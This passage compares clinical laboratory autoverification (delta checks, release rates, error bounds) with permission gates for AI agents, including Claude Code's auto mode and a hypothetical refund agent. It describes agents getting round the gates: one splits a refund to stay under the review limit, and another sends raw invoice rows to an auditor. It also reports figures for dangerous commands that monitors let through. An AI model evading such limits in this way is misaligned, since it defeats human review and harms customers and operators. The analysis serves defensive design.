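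Miler and colleagues checked 246,579 results, of which their rules released 198,879. The specialists would have held 45 of those released, all of which received a risk priority number of 0. The researchers concluded that autoverification posed no significant risk to patients. That is reassuring about common failures, but a rare and serious failure could easily be absent from the sample. If one occurred in every 100,000 released results, there would be about a one in seven chance that a sample of this size contained none.

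Multiplying the scores can also hide how severe a failure is. On scales from 1 to 10, a failure that could kill a patient, with severity 10, likelihood 1 and detection difficulty 3, scores 30. A nuisance with severity 2, likelihood 5 and the same detection difficulty gets the same score. A laboratory that holds all critical values for human review avoids this problem because it decides by severity, however unlikely an error is.

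### Rules for an agent's actions

Actions such as deleting a file have no reference range to check against, but a rule can sort them by how much damage they can do and whether anyone can undo it. Claude Code's auto mode largely does this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fixed allowlist of tools that run without further checks because they cannot change anything, such as those for reading files, searching text and navigating code. Edits inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere go to a second model, which applies more than twenty rules for blocking actions, in four groups.

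| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Overwriting a repository's history, mass-deleting cloud storage, sending internal data outside |
| Degrade security | Disabling logs, installing lasting access keys, changing the agent's own permissions |
| Cross trust boundaries | Running code from outside repositories, searching credential stores for usable tokens |
| Bypass review or affect others | Pushing directly to the main branch, deploying to production, changing jobs the agent didn't create |

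A few narrow exceptions let harmless actions through, such as installing a package that the project already lists. The user's instructions can also authorise an action that a rule would otherwise block, but only if they specifically cover it. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. Hard denials apply even when the user requests the action. For example, Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denials.

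A laboratory result must pass every check, whereas an agent's action can run if it is on the allowlist, is an edit inside the project, or clears the block rules. One careless allowlist entry can therefore let an action run without passing any other check, so auto mode sets aside the broad shell permissions that many users have written.

Some rules need information that the command doesn't contain. Uploading code to the team's private repository is routine, but uploading the same code to a public one is a leak, so auto mode checks the destination first. It also checks what the repository would lose before a command that could discard unsaved work. Laboratories use haemolysis indices for a similar reason, because a potassium value alone doesn't show that the cells have burst.

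### A rule set for a refund agent

A hypothetical online shop has an agent that can read orders, issue refunds, send replacements and write to customers. Every refund must meet all the refund rules below. The figures are invented.

| Kind of rule | Rule |
|---|---|
| Allowlist | The agent may read the customer's own orders and the refund policy, and add notes to a case file that keeps earlier versions. |
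| Refund: system status | The payment service and order database passed their latest hourly test. |
| Refund: errors | No tool returned an error or an empty field in this case. |
| Refund: request | The signed-in customer named the order and asked for a refund. |
| Refund: range | The amount is above zero and in the order's currency. |
| Refund: limit | The amount is $80 or less. |
| Refund: consistency | All refunds on the order, including this one, total no more than the customer paid. |
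| Refund: process | The carrier has scanned the returned parcel or recorded the delivery as lost or damaged. |
| Refund: repeat | No earlier refund request on this order is waiting for a person. |
| Replacement | The carrier has recorded the delivery as lost or damaged, the item costs $80 or less, and it will go to the original address. |
| Message | It goes to the customer's registered address, and any amount in it matches the payment record. |
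| Always hold | Any payment or replacement if the account has an open fraud case or bank dispute, or if the customer reports an injury. |
| Hard denial | Paying a card or account that didn't pay for the order, changing payment details, editing these rules, switching off the log, or sending customer data outside the company. |
| Everything else | Hold. |

The shop could set the $80 limit at the 98th percentile of the refunds its staff approved last year. The limit would reproduce any bad habits in those decisions, as a laboratory's percentile limits do.

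Several of the other rules guard against problems that laboratories and Anthropic have already had. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The request rule is meant to prevent agents from guessing about orders in the same way. The process rule resembles one at Mayo. If a sample needed treatment by hand, Mayo's gate holds the result until someone confirms that the treatment took place. Çinpolat's laboratory has a version of the repeat rule. Once its gate has held a result, any repeat of that test also goes to a specialist, whatever the new value. Without such a rule, the refund agent could ask for $120, fail, and keep trying smaller amounts until one passed.

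The hard denials apply even when someone has approved the agent's action. For example, if a customer's card has expired and the refund must go elsewhere, an employee has to make the payment in a separate system.

### When every step passes

A customer paid $150 for a lamp, and the carrier recorded it as damaged. The shop wants a person to check any refund above $80, but the agent issues two refunds of $75 instead of one for $150. Both pass every rule, including the repeat rule, which doesn't apply because the agent never submitted the full amount. The customer may deserve the refund, but nobody has checked. The shop can fix this by applying the limit to the total refunded on each order.

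That fix leaves another gap. Suppose the lamp cost $75, and the agent refunds it and then sends a replacement. Both actions pass, because the refund rules count only refunds and the replacement rule doesn't count them. A rule against sending a replacement after a refund would miss a replacement followed by a refund. A better rule limits the total value the customer receives for an order, counting refunds and replacements together. This works whichever action comes first, and for any longer sequence, without anyone having to list the sequences.

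Running totals can also reveal faults spread across many customers. At Çinpolat's laboratory, the electrolyte errors were too small for its rules to catch in any single result. Gül and colleagues' laboratory also checks the average of the latest 20 patient results and sends staff a text message if it moves too far. Suppose potassium varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L. If the patients are unrelated, the average of 20 results has a standard deviation of 0.5/√20, or about 0.11 mmol/L. A drift of 0.3 mmol/L is unremarkable in one patient's result but is about 2.7 standard deviations in the average. The shop could pause all automatic refunds when the hourly total is far above normal, although a busy sale might cause many false holds.

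Some harmful sequences of actions have no running total that a rule could cap. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the auditor was supposed to receive summary totals, but the agent's file contained raw rows. The rules in Anthropic's auto mode cover some of these sequences. The gate treats commands chained on one line as a single action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the gate evaluates what the script does. A rule that checks only the recipient and the file name would release the invoice file. To block it, the gate would have to examine the contents or keep a record of where they came from, and it would also need the user's original instruction to determine that raw rows were off limits.

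## Delta checks: comparing an output with earlier ones

A potassium result can pass its limit check, consistency checks and every other rule for a single sample, and still belong to the wrong patient. If a nurse puts one patient's name on another patient's tube, the analyser measures the blood correctly, and the results are consistent with each other because they all come from one person. Laboratories call this error *wrong blood in tube*. To detect it, they use a *delta check*, which holds a new result if it differs from the named patient's earlier one by more than a set limit.

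Hong, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, trace the idea to Nosanchuk and Gottmann, who proposed it in 1974 as a way to find misidentified specimens. Ladenson then used a computer to make the comparison. Barcodes have since made mix-ups rarer, and Hong and colleagues consider the check more useful today for noticing real changes in a patient's condition. But if a release rule holds a result because of a real change, that is a false hold, since the result is correct.

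### How large a change is too large

Suppose a patient's potassium was 4.2 mmol/L two days ago and is 5.3 today. Hong and colleagues list four common ways to express such a change.

| Measure | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | 5.3 − 4.2 | 1.1 mmol/L |
| Percent change | (5.3 − 4.2) / 4.2 | 26% |
| Absolute change per day | 1.1 / 2 | 0.55 mmol/L per day |
| Percent change per day | 26% / 2 | 13% per day |

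Rimac and colleagues suggest absolute limits for substances that the body keeps within a narrow range, such as potassium, and percentage limits for enzymes, which can change much more. A laboratory can set the limit from staff experience or from the spread of past changes. It can also calculate a *reference change value* (RCV), the largest change that measurement error and ordinary biological variation would plausibly produce on their own:

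RCV = √2 × z × √(CVa² + CVi²)

CVa, the analytical variation, is the standard deviation of repeated measurements of the same material, as a percentage of their mean. CVi, the within-person biological variation, is how much a person's true level varies around its own average, also as a percentage. The two are independent, so their squares add. The factor √2 is there because both the earlier and the current result vary. The multiplier z sets how unusual a change must be before the check holds the result. With z = 2.58, 99% of changes in people whose condition is stable should stay within the limit.

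For potassium, Hong and colleagues use a CVa of 1.40% and a CVi of 4.60%, which give an RCV of about 17.5%. The 26% rise would fail this limit, but it would pass the one their hospital used for inpatients, a change of 1.2 mmol/L.

*Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared an RCV with a fixed limit on about 48,000 results at a Beijing hospital. HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, and it reflects average blood glucose over two to three months. With a CVa of 2% and a CVi of 1.2%, the RCV is 1.414 × 2.58 × √(2² + 1.2²), or 8.5%. The fixed limit was a change of 0.5 percentage points. Under the RCV, 98.8% of results passed, compared with 95.4% under the fixed limit.

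The gap comes from patients with high HbA1c. The fixed limit of half a point equals the 8.5% RCV when the earlier result is 5.9%, so it is stricter than the RCV above that level and looser below it. A fall from 8.0% to 7.4% exceeds the fixed limit but, as a relative change of 7.5%, stays within the RCV. This was true of the changes in 1,618 patients, 82.3% of whom had diabetes or prediabetes. Those conditions can make HbA1c fluctuate more, so most of the extra releases were probably sound. But Gao and colleagues compared only how many results each limit passed, and a high pass rate doesn't show that a limit catches errors, since a limit of 50% would have passed nearly everything.

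At Hong and colleagues' hospital, the RCV instead held more inpatient results than the existing limits did for 15 of the 17 tests.

| Test | Inpatient results held by the hospital's limits | Held by the 99% RCV |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Potassium | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Creatinine | 2.1% | 8.2% |
| Glucose | 2.5% | 35.3% |
| Direct bilirubin | 14.0% | 2.9% |

If every patient had been stable, the RCV would have held about 1% of results for each test. But researchers mostly measure CVi in healthy people, whereas hospital patients are ill and receiving treatment. Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (*Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, 2026) found the same problem with creatinine, a marker of kidney function. They ran control samples every two hours for a week to rule out instrument error, and 17% of the 5,484 results they compared still exceeded the RCV.

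Hong and colleagues reduced alerts by ignoring pairs in which both results were normal. For cholesterol, this cut the share of inpatient results held from 13.2% to 2.3%. Delta checks were invented to find mix-ups between people, but this rule misses any mix-up in which both people have normal results.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate delta check produces mostly false alerts, because mix-ups are rare. Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, cite an estimate of about 1 mix-up in 1,000 samples, which they consider too low because many go unreported. Suppose a check holds 90% of mix-ups (its sensitivity) and releases 95% of correctly labelled samples (its specificity). In 100,000 samples, it would produce these results:

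| | Held | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix-up | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correctly labelled | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alerts, or 1.8%, are true. This share is the check's *positive predictive value* (PPV). Catching all 100 mix-ups would raise the PPV only to 2.0%, but holding 0.5% of correctly labelled samples instead of 5% would raise it to 15%.

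The share was even lower in practice. *Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017) covers 4,505 testing episodes from 49 laboratories in which at least one delta check had raised an alert. Only 12 episodes (0.3%) involved a mislabelled sample, though staff didn't investigate every alert and may have missed other mislabelled samples. The checks more often found interference (77 episodes), contamination (62) and clotting (51). In 1,472 episodes, the cause was a physiological change in the patient.

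False alerts take up staff time, and staff can respond by ignoring them. The median laboratory in the study had only 3 alerts per 1,000 tests, according to CAP Today, but a tenth of the laboratories left almost 80% or more of their alerts uninvestigated. Hong and colleagues' hospital had 39 alerts per 1,000 inpatient tests, which they considered too many.

An alert also doesn't show which of the two results is wrong. In the 49 laboratories, 23.8% of the testing problems involved the earlier sample, yet staff checked the current sample 36 times as often as the earlier one. A delta check can therefore reveal an error in a result the laboratory has already released, but only if someone looks for it.

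### Checking several tests together

Two people often have similar results on any one test, so a single delta check misses many mix-ups. Rimac and colleagues recommend choosing tests with a low *index of individuality*, which is the within-person variation divided by the variation between people. They give an index of 0.74 for potassium and 0.27 for creatinine. If analytical variation is 1.4% for potassium and 2.5% for creatinine, their figures imply that a 99% RCV would hold only about 11% of swaps between healthy people for potassium and 44% for creatinine, assuming normally distributed results.

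The index isn't reliable for every group of patients. Tan, Markus and colleagues (2020), in *Optimized Delta Check Rules for Detecting Misidentified Specimens in Children*, evaluated 57 tests using genuine and swapped results and found that the index correlated poorly with accuracy. Even with the best limit for each test, accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.81. Guessing would score 0.50 on an even mix of genuine and swapped pairs.

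Using several delta checks catches more errors but also holds more sound reports. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, applied limits for 18 tests to 43 real erroneous reports from a Barcelona hospital. Of the 12 mislabelled samples, the potassium limit caught 6 and the creatinine limit caught 10. Together, the limits caught all 12, as well as the other 31 errors, which came from samples contaminated by intravenous fluid or medication. But staff had already found all 43 errors through their usual review, so the test probably left out the errors that are hardest to notice. Each limit was set to hold about 10% of results, so five unrelated limits would hold about 41% of sound reports.

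Machine-learning models can avoid some of these false holds by analyzing all the changes together. Suppose five unrelated tests each shift by twice the standard deviation expected between two results from a stable patient. Each shift is within the 99% limit, but five shifts at least that large would occur together by chance in only about 1 in 5 million pairs. Real tests are often related, so a model has to learn which combinations of changes are normal.

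To train such a model, researchers take pairs of results from the same patients and replace the later result in about half of the pairs with another patient's. This gives them thousands of known errors. Sürmeli and colleagues achieved an F1 score (which combines PPV and sensitivity) above 90% with three measurements from a blood count. The most informative measurements were the average size of the red cells and how much their size varies. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control* (Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria, 2024) reviews a direct comparison by Mitani and colleagues, in which a multi-test model had a PPV of 43.5%, compared with 0.4% for ordinary delta checks.

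Tests that simulate mix-ups by swapping half of the pairs can give misleading results, because real mix-ups are much rarer. The chemical pathologist Chris Farrell put the real rate at about 0.03% in *A machine learning model for the routine detection of wrong blood*, a Clinical Chemistry podcast episode. At that rate, if a model had 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, only 3% of the samples it flagged would be mix-ups. Lorde and colleagues also describe a live trial by Rosenbaum and Baron, whose model flagged 217 samples. The researchers reviewed the records of 23 of those patients and concluded that most of the changes had medical explanations, such as dialysis.

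The best live evidence comes from Farrell, Makuni and colleagues (2023), in *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection of Wrong Blood*. They ran a model for 22 weeks on 38,187 blood counts that had passed a public hospital laboratory's routine checks. Each week, they tested the blood group and red-cell type of the five samples that the model rated most likely to be mix-ups. Of the 110 samples tested, 12 were real mix-ups that the routine checks had missed, a PPV of 10.9%. They didn't test the other samples, so the model's miss rate is unknown. They picked the samples at the end of each week, after the laboratory had reported the results, so the model audited released results rather than holding them for review.

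To use the model as a gate, a laboratory needs a fixed threshold for the predicted probability. Farrell described a strict threshold that would flag 4 samples in 10,000 with a PPV of 60%, and would still find three quarters of the mix-ups that a more sensitive threshold found. In a sample of this size, that is about 15 flags, of which about 9 are mix-ups, so the true PPV could be quite different.

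Graham and colleagues tested the effect of the threshold at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, using validation data in which simulated mix-ups were rare. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) reports that the PPV, the share of alerts that were true, ranged from 0.01 to 0.67 for blood counts that included a breakdown of white cells. A higher threshold generally makes alerts more reliable, but it can also increase the number of missed mix-ups. Clinicians told the researchers that about 20% of alerts would have to be true. Graham said in another podcast episode, Clinical Chemistry's *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood*, that the model had reached this level with very few or no missed mix-ups.

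### Missing results and steady errors

A delta check needs an earlier result, and many patients don't have one. At the Barcelona hospital, between 46% and 63% of results had an earlier result from the same patient, depending on the test. In Yilmaz and colleagues' laboratory, 27% of creatinine results had no earlier result from the past year. Patients who arrive at night or at weekends are more likely to be new emergency cases, so the check is often unavailable for people who need urgent treatment. A laboratory has to decide whether to hold these results or release them based on its other rules.

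Accepting older results lets delta checks cover more new results, but it gives the patient's condition more time to change. Rimac and colleagues suggest an interval of two to five days for routine chemistry in hospitals, and a much longer one in primary care. A short interval also makes it more likely that the laboratory still has the earlier sample and can test it again.

A delta check misses a steady instrument error, however recent the earlier result is. If an analyser reads 10% too high on both days, both results are wrong but the percent change is correct. A delta check can also miss a new error. If a creatinine analyser suddenly reads 15% too high and the RCV is 19%, the error will push only some patients' changes over the limit.

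Yilmaz and colleagues try to detect such errors by counting failed delta checks across patients. Their system takes the latest 20 patients with an earlier result, subtracts the number of excessive falls from the number of excessive rises, and converts the difference to a percentage. It sounds an alarm if this figure goes beyond +35% or −30% three times in a row. When the researchers added a 15% error to real results, the alarm came after a median of 34 affected patients for readings that were too high and 29 for readings that were too low. The system missed 4 of 55 simulated upward errors and raised a false alarm in 8 of 55 batches with no added error. The method works only for new errors, because the changes return to normal once the earlier results contain the same error.

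### What an agent's delta check could compare

A delta check for an AI agent could compare a system's state before and after an action, an output with earlier outputs for the same case, or a session with the agent's usual pattern of actions.

Comparing the system before and after a change is the most developed of these. Suppose a shop asks its agent to correct one customer's address. The harness could apply the change to a copy of the database, count the rows that differ, and hold the change unless exactly one row differs. Unlike a new patient, a database always has an earlier state, and the count has no measurement error. Developers already make similar comparisons with git, and Claude Code's auto mode makes one before commands that could discard unsaved work. Anthropic's experiment tested auto mode's check as a whole, so it doesn't show how much this comparison contributes.

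The size of a change is also only a rough sign of whether it is right. If the agent changes the wrong customer's address, only one row differs, just as if it had changed the right one. Sending customer data to an outsider may not change the database at all. Large changes can also be correct. A developer who asks an agent to rename a function throughout a project wants hundreds of lines to change, just as a doctor expects dialysis to change a patient's results.

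Comparing outputs for the same case is closer to the laboratory's method. If the agent recommends a $40 refund for a damaged lamp on Monday and $75 on Wednesday, and nothing about the case has changed, at least one recommendation needs correcting, possibly Monday's. This check could also reveal that the agent had opened another customer's file. But if the agent misreads the refund policy in the same way each time, its answers will agree and the check will miss the mistake, just as it would miss a steady error in a laboratory analyser. The check also can't be used on a customer's first request, because there is no earlier output to compare with the new one.

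A *behavioural baseline* is a record of what an agent normally does, such as how many customer records it opens per case. If the usual number is two or three and one session opens 400, the harness could pause it. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests when they also saw the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps. But the reviewers compared an action with the rest of its own session, so the experiment doesn't show how well a baseline from other sessions would work.

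Such a baseline would have the same problem with rare errors. If 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, a check with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a PPV of about 0.2%. Combining several signs, such as the number of records opened, the tools used and the destinations contacted, might help, as it does for blood counts. But this requires detailed logs, which most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* didn't keep.

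Baselines can also be wrong from the start or go out of date. Sürmeli and colleagues acknowledge that their data probably contained unrecognised mix-ups, which they had to treat as normal. If an agent was already opening too many records when logging began, its baseline would include that behaviour. Yilmaz and colleagues excluded patients whose earlier result came from a different measuring system. A shop that replaces the model behind its agent may need a new baseline, since a difference between the models could look like a fault.

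The main thing missing for agents is a measured counterpart of biological variation. Developers can estimate something like CVa by running an agent on the same case many times and recording how much its outputs vary. CVi is harder to estimate. Researchers measure it by repeatedly testing people whose condition is stable, but an agent's correct output depends on what the user wants and what has happened since the last request. Many outputs also aren't numbers, so there is no obvious way to calculate the percentage change between two emails, for example. Without these measurements, nobody can calculate an RCV that 99% of sound outputs should stay within.

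The shop could still set limits from its own records. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro used the 5th and 95th percentiles of past changes, and the shop could do the same with changes between successive refund recommendations for the same order. These limits would determine roughly how many outputs the check holds, but not how many errors it catches. To estimate that, the shop could copy the laboratories' swapping method by attaching one customer's recommendation to another customer's order and counting how often the check holds it. The test would cover only mix-ups, and it would show what share of alerts would be true only if the swaps were as rare as real mix-ups.

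## Release rate and escaped errors

A gate's release rate measures how much reviewing it saves. Nuanin, Tientadakul and colleagues (2020), in *Autoverification Improved Process Efficiency, Reduced Staff Workload, and Enhanced Staff Satisfaction*, calculated the saving at Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok. Technologists there took an average of 7 seconds to review a requisition sheet, the form that lists the tests a doctor has ordered, and the laboratory received 2,669 sheets a day. Reviewing them all took about 310 minutes a day, or 1.17 full-time jobs over a year. The gate released 65% of the sheets, which saved 0.76 of a job (0.65 × 1.17).

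The release rate would be the same even if half the released results were wrong. For example, Siriraj's laboratory decided that its gate should release every result for D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting, so the release rate for that test was 100% regardless of its error rate.

### Published release rates

According to Çinpolat, published rates typically start above 75% and in rare cases reach 95%, but some fall well outside that range. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2019) describes a gate for four clotting tests at a hospital in Shenyang, China. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one for five thyroid tests at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. The table compares these two gates with Siriraj's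 and three from earlier sections.

| Laboratory | Tests | Published | Size | Unit counted | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Core chemistry | 2014 | Whole core laboratory, after 13 years | Result | 99.5% |
| Hatay | 30 biochemical tests | 2022 | 2,025,948 results | Result | 77–85% |
| Siriraj | Chemistry | 2020 | 123,957 results in all, on 13,342 sheets | Test | 95% |
| Siriraj | Coagulation | 2020 | As above | Test | 85% |
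| Siriraj | Urine microscopy | 2020 | As above | Test | 42% |
| Siriraj | Haematology | 2020 | As above | Test | 39% |
| Siriraj | All four together | 2020 | As above | Requisition sheet | 65% |
| Shenyang | Coagulation | 2019 | 83,699 samples | Whole sample | 79% |
| Peking Union | Thyroid | 2026 | 57,488 specimens, then 17,812 | Whole specimen | 75%, then 78% |
| 20 Chinese hospitals | Chemistry | 2022 | 20,996 reports | Whole report | 50%, then 74% |

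Much of the spread in release rates comes from whether tests or whole samples are counted. At Shenyang, each clotting test passed 91% to 96% of the time, but a sample counted as released only if all four passed. In July 2017, the product of the four pass rates was 75%, close to the 78% of samples that the gate released. The five thyroid tests each passed 83% to 91% of the time. If their failures had been unrelated, only 56% of specimens would have passed all five, but 75% did. Thyroid hormones regulate one another, so a patient with an abnormal result on one test often has abnormal results on others.

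The unit of counting also helps explain Siriraj's low rate for haematology. Nuanin and colleagues count a complete blood count as one test, although about a dozen of its many measurements can trigger a hold. They count sodium and potassium as separate chemistry tests, so the chemistry rate would probably be lower if they counted whole panels. Counting alone does not explain Iowa's lead, however. Results from its basic metabolic panel had a release rate of 99.6%, according to *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center*. The panel has eight tests, so about 97% of complete panels would pass even if every failure fell in a different panel.

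The release rate also depends on the limits. Gül and colleagues compared three sets of limits at Hatay, where the gate released 77% of results with reference ranges, 83% with widened ranges and 85% with percentiles. In Beijing, results outside the limits caused 70% of the remaining holds even after the laboratory had widened the limits for three of the thyroid tests. *A Model to Establish Autoverification* identifies the limits for manual review as the most critical step in determining the release rate.

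A gate can also release more outputs by letting one check overrule another. At Siriraj, a result that fails its limit check can still pass if it is close enough to the patient's earlier result. This helps with chronically ill patients, whose results may be abnormal but stable.

The best evidence on patient mix comes from the 20 Chinese hospitals, which all used the same analysers and reagents. Under the same rules, one hospital's gate released only 43% of its reports, compared with 74% in the pooled sample. Zhu and colleagues raised that hospital's rate by recalculating its delta limits from its own records. Cancer patients present a similar problem because treatment and disease can push correct results far outside the usual limits. At a Beijing cancer hospital, Yan, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the limits three times and replaced the usual delta check with a comparison against the patient's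 own historical extremes (*Establishing and validating of an laboratory information system‐based auto‐verification system*, 2019).

Some results are held for reasons other than suspected errors. Iowa's lowest release rates were for tests of certain drug levels and antibody fragments, mostly because staff had to dilute the samples by hand and file the results themselves.

### How the studies looked for escapes

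The studies checked for escaped errors in very different ways.

| Study | Who checked | Released outputs checked | Judged faulty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, May 2017 | A technologist and a specialist, every sample | 10,828 | 5 | 0.05% |
| Wang and colleagues, June 2017 | The same, after a rule change | 11,257 | 0 | 0% |
| Zhu and colleagues, final version | An expert panel, old reports | 15,511 | 442 | 2.8% |
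| Gül and colleagues | Seven reviewers separately, old reports | 255 | 6 to 45 | 2.4–17.6% |
| Nuanin and colleagues | Five technologists, with pathologists settling disputes, old requests | 382 | 0 | 0% |
| Gao and colleagues | Two senior technologists, a 1-in-30 sample | 151 | 0 | 0% |

The Shenyang study has the strongest design of these, because staff reviewed every sample while the gate ran on separate computers. In May, the gate would have released results from five samples that probably contained tiny clots. The laboratory then added rules to hold suspicious combinations of results, such as slow clotting with low fibrinogen (a clotting protein), even when each value was within its own limits. In June, the reviewers found no escaped errors. If the underlying error rate had been the same in both months, there would have been about a 3% chance of all five falling in May, so the new rules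 probably helped.

The shares in the table can't be used to rank the gates by safety, because each study defines "faulty" differently. Zhu and colleagues counted a report as faulty if the panel would have held it, so some of those reports may have been correct. The shares in all the studies may also be too low, because they leave out errors that both the gate and the reviewers missed. Farrell and colleagues found 12 such errors by testing the blood group of samples whose results had already passed routine checks.

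The 20-hospital study shows what happened to escapes when the release rate rose. The original gate released 10,394 reports, of which the panel would have held 203. The final version released 15,511, of which the panel would have held 442, so the released-output error rate rose from 2.0% to 2.8%. The 5,117 additional reports included 239 that the panel would have held, an error rate of 4.7%, more than twice the original gate's. A laboratory deciding whether to widen its limits should look at the error rate among the additional releases, since the average includes the easy cases that the old limits already let through.

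Two of the other studies measured escaped errors for one version of the gate but got their highest release rate from another. Gül and colleagues' reviewers checked reports released under the middle set of limits, so there is no error figure for the 85% release rate at Hatay. The thyroid team rechecked released specimens during a five-day trial, then widened three limits and evaluated the final version on its release rate and speed.

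### What a clean sample can rule out

The thyroid trial processed 5,913 specimens and released 4,540 of them. Two senior technologists rechecked 151 of the released specimens and found nothing wrong. If 23 of the 4,540 (0.5%) had been faulty, a random sample of 151 would still have contained none of them almost half the time.

The general calculation is short. Suppose a share α of released outputs is faulty. The chance that one randomly chosen output is sound is 1 − α, and the chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − α)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of α or more, the sample must be large enough that this chance is no greater than some small number δ:

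(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

Researchers usually set δ at 5%. A laboratory must then check 59 outputs and find no errors to rule out an error rate of 5%, 299 to rule out 1%, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. For small error rates, the upper bound on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs checked.

For the thyroid trial, solving the equation with n = 151 gives an upper bound of 1.96%. The data are therefore compatible with anywhere from 0 to 89 faulty results among the 4,540 released. The bound is the highest error rate consistent with the sample, not an estimate of the actual rate.

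The upper bound on the error rate depends far more on the size of the sample than on the number of outputs released. A sample of 151 with no errors would give almost the same 2% bound for 4.5 million released specimens, but 2% would then be 90,000 faulty results. According to the thyroid paper's methods section, senior technologists reviewed every result in the trial, but the results section reports the 1-in-30 sample. If they reviewed all 4,540 and found no errors, the upper bound would be 0.07%, or about 3 results.

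The same calculation applies to miss rates, with faulty outputs as the sample. Nuanin and colleagues report 100% sensitivity for Siriraj's gate, meaning that it caught all eight faulty reports in their test. A gate that misses 31% of faulty reports would still catch all eight about 5% of the time. Shenyang's gate caught all 892 faulty samples in June 2017, which limits its miss rate to about 0.3%.

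If the checker finds an error, the sample has to grow. Ruling out a 1% error rate takes 299 outputs with no errors, but 473 with one. Checking another 299 and reporting only the clean batch would be misleading because it leaves out the error already found.

The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every fault. If reviewers notice only half of them, the upper bound for the thyroid trial doubles to about 4%. The trial gives some reason to doubt that assumption. The technologists also rechecked a tenth of the 1,373 specimens that the gate had held, and reported no false holds. But once the gate was in regular use, of 381 held specimens that staff sampled, 36 (9.4%) had been held only because they fell outside limits that the team later decided were too strict. At that rate, the trial sample should have contained about 13 false holds. The technologists may have counted a hold as correct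 whenever it followed the rules. If they judged released specimens the same way, they checked whether the gate had applied its rules correctly, which is a weaker test than checking whether the results were right.

### A false-negative rate without a denominator

Results for machine-learning gates can also be hard to interpret. In 2025, Zhu, Feng and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied the 20 hospitals, published a verification system they had developed from 6,382 biochemistry reports. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad write that the system released 88.14% of reports in double-blind operational testing, with a false-negative rate of 0.62%. Their review doesn't give the number of reports tested or the denominator used for the false-negative rate.

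A false-negative rate is normally the share of faulty reports that are missed, and the 20-hospital study uses the term that way. Nuanin and colleagues instead divide the number of misses by all 500 requests in their test. Some readers might also take 0.62% to be the share of released reports that were faulty. These three interpretations give different results for 10,000 reports, of which the system would release 8,814 and hold 1,186.

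| What the 0.62% is a share of | Faulty reports released | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports | At most 7 | 0.62% |
| Released reports | 55 | At least 4.4% |
| All reports | 62 | At least 5.0% |

The limits in the table come from assuming that every held report was faulty. If some holds were false, the first reading would give fewer escapes, and the other two would give higher miss rates. The number of faulty reports released therefore differs at least sevenfold between the first reading and the others. The standard meaning is the most likely, but the published figures don't confirm it. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad ask future studies to report false releases and false holds separately. Those studies would also need to publish the counts, so that readers could calculate whichever rate they need and its uncertainty.

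### Complaints as a measure of error

Since 2019, the autoverification system at KingMed, a Chinese laboratory company, has released more than 3.5 million reports without a clinical complaint. By the zero-error formula, the error rate would be below one in a million, but only if every faulty report led to a complaint. For that to happen, a doctor has to notice that the result is wrong, suspect the laboratory and report it. A potassium reading of 4.8 that should have been 3.9 looks normal, so the doctor has no reason to question it.

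The record limits only the number of faults that lead to complaints, which is probably no more than about three. The number of faulty reports depends on how often a fault leads to a complaint. If one in 100 does, there could be 300 faulty reports among the 3.5 million, but if one in 10,000 does, there could be 30,000, or 0.9%. Choosing between these figures requires a separate measurement of how often doctors notice and report errors.

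Siriraj's error records have a similar weakness. Nuanin and colleagues counted errors from staff incident reports, records of non-conformities and customer complaints. They found 7 errors in 848,377 tests in the month before autoverification and 1 in 870,511 in a month afterwards. The gate may have prevented some errors by applying its rules consistently. But staff also looked at fewer results, and they can't report a problem with a result they don't see. Either effect would reduce the number of reports. In Shenyang, reviewers found 5 faulty samples among the 10,828 that its gate would have released in May 2017, or about 460 per million. The laboratories differ, and Siriraj counted tests rather than samples, but the gap is large enough to suggest that routine records miss many errors.

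Complaints are still useful as an alarm. One complaint can reveal a fault that no rule covers, and several about the same test in one day may point to a failing analyser.

### Release rates and error rates for AI agents

Most published figures for agents are miss rates from experiments. The table groups the main figures from earlier sections by what they measure.

| Figure | Denominator | Kind of rate |
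|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts | All prompts | Release rate, with a person as the gate |
| Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, and auto mode's check allowed 11% | Faulty actions | Miss rate |
| Hossain and colleagues' reviewers approved 24% to 55% of unsafe requests | Faulty actions | Miss rate |
| Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers failed to fix 61% of silent defects | Faulty outputs | Miss rate |
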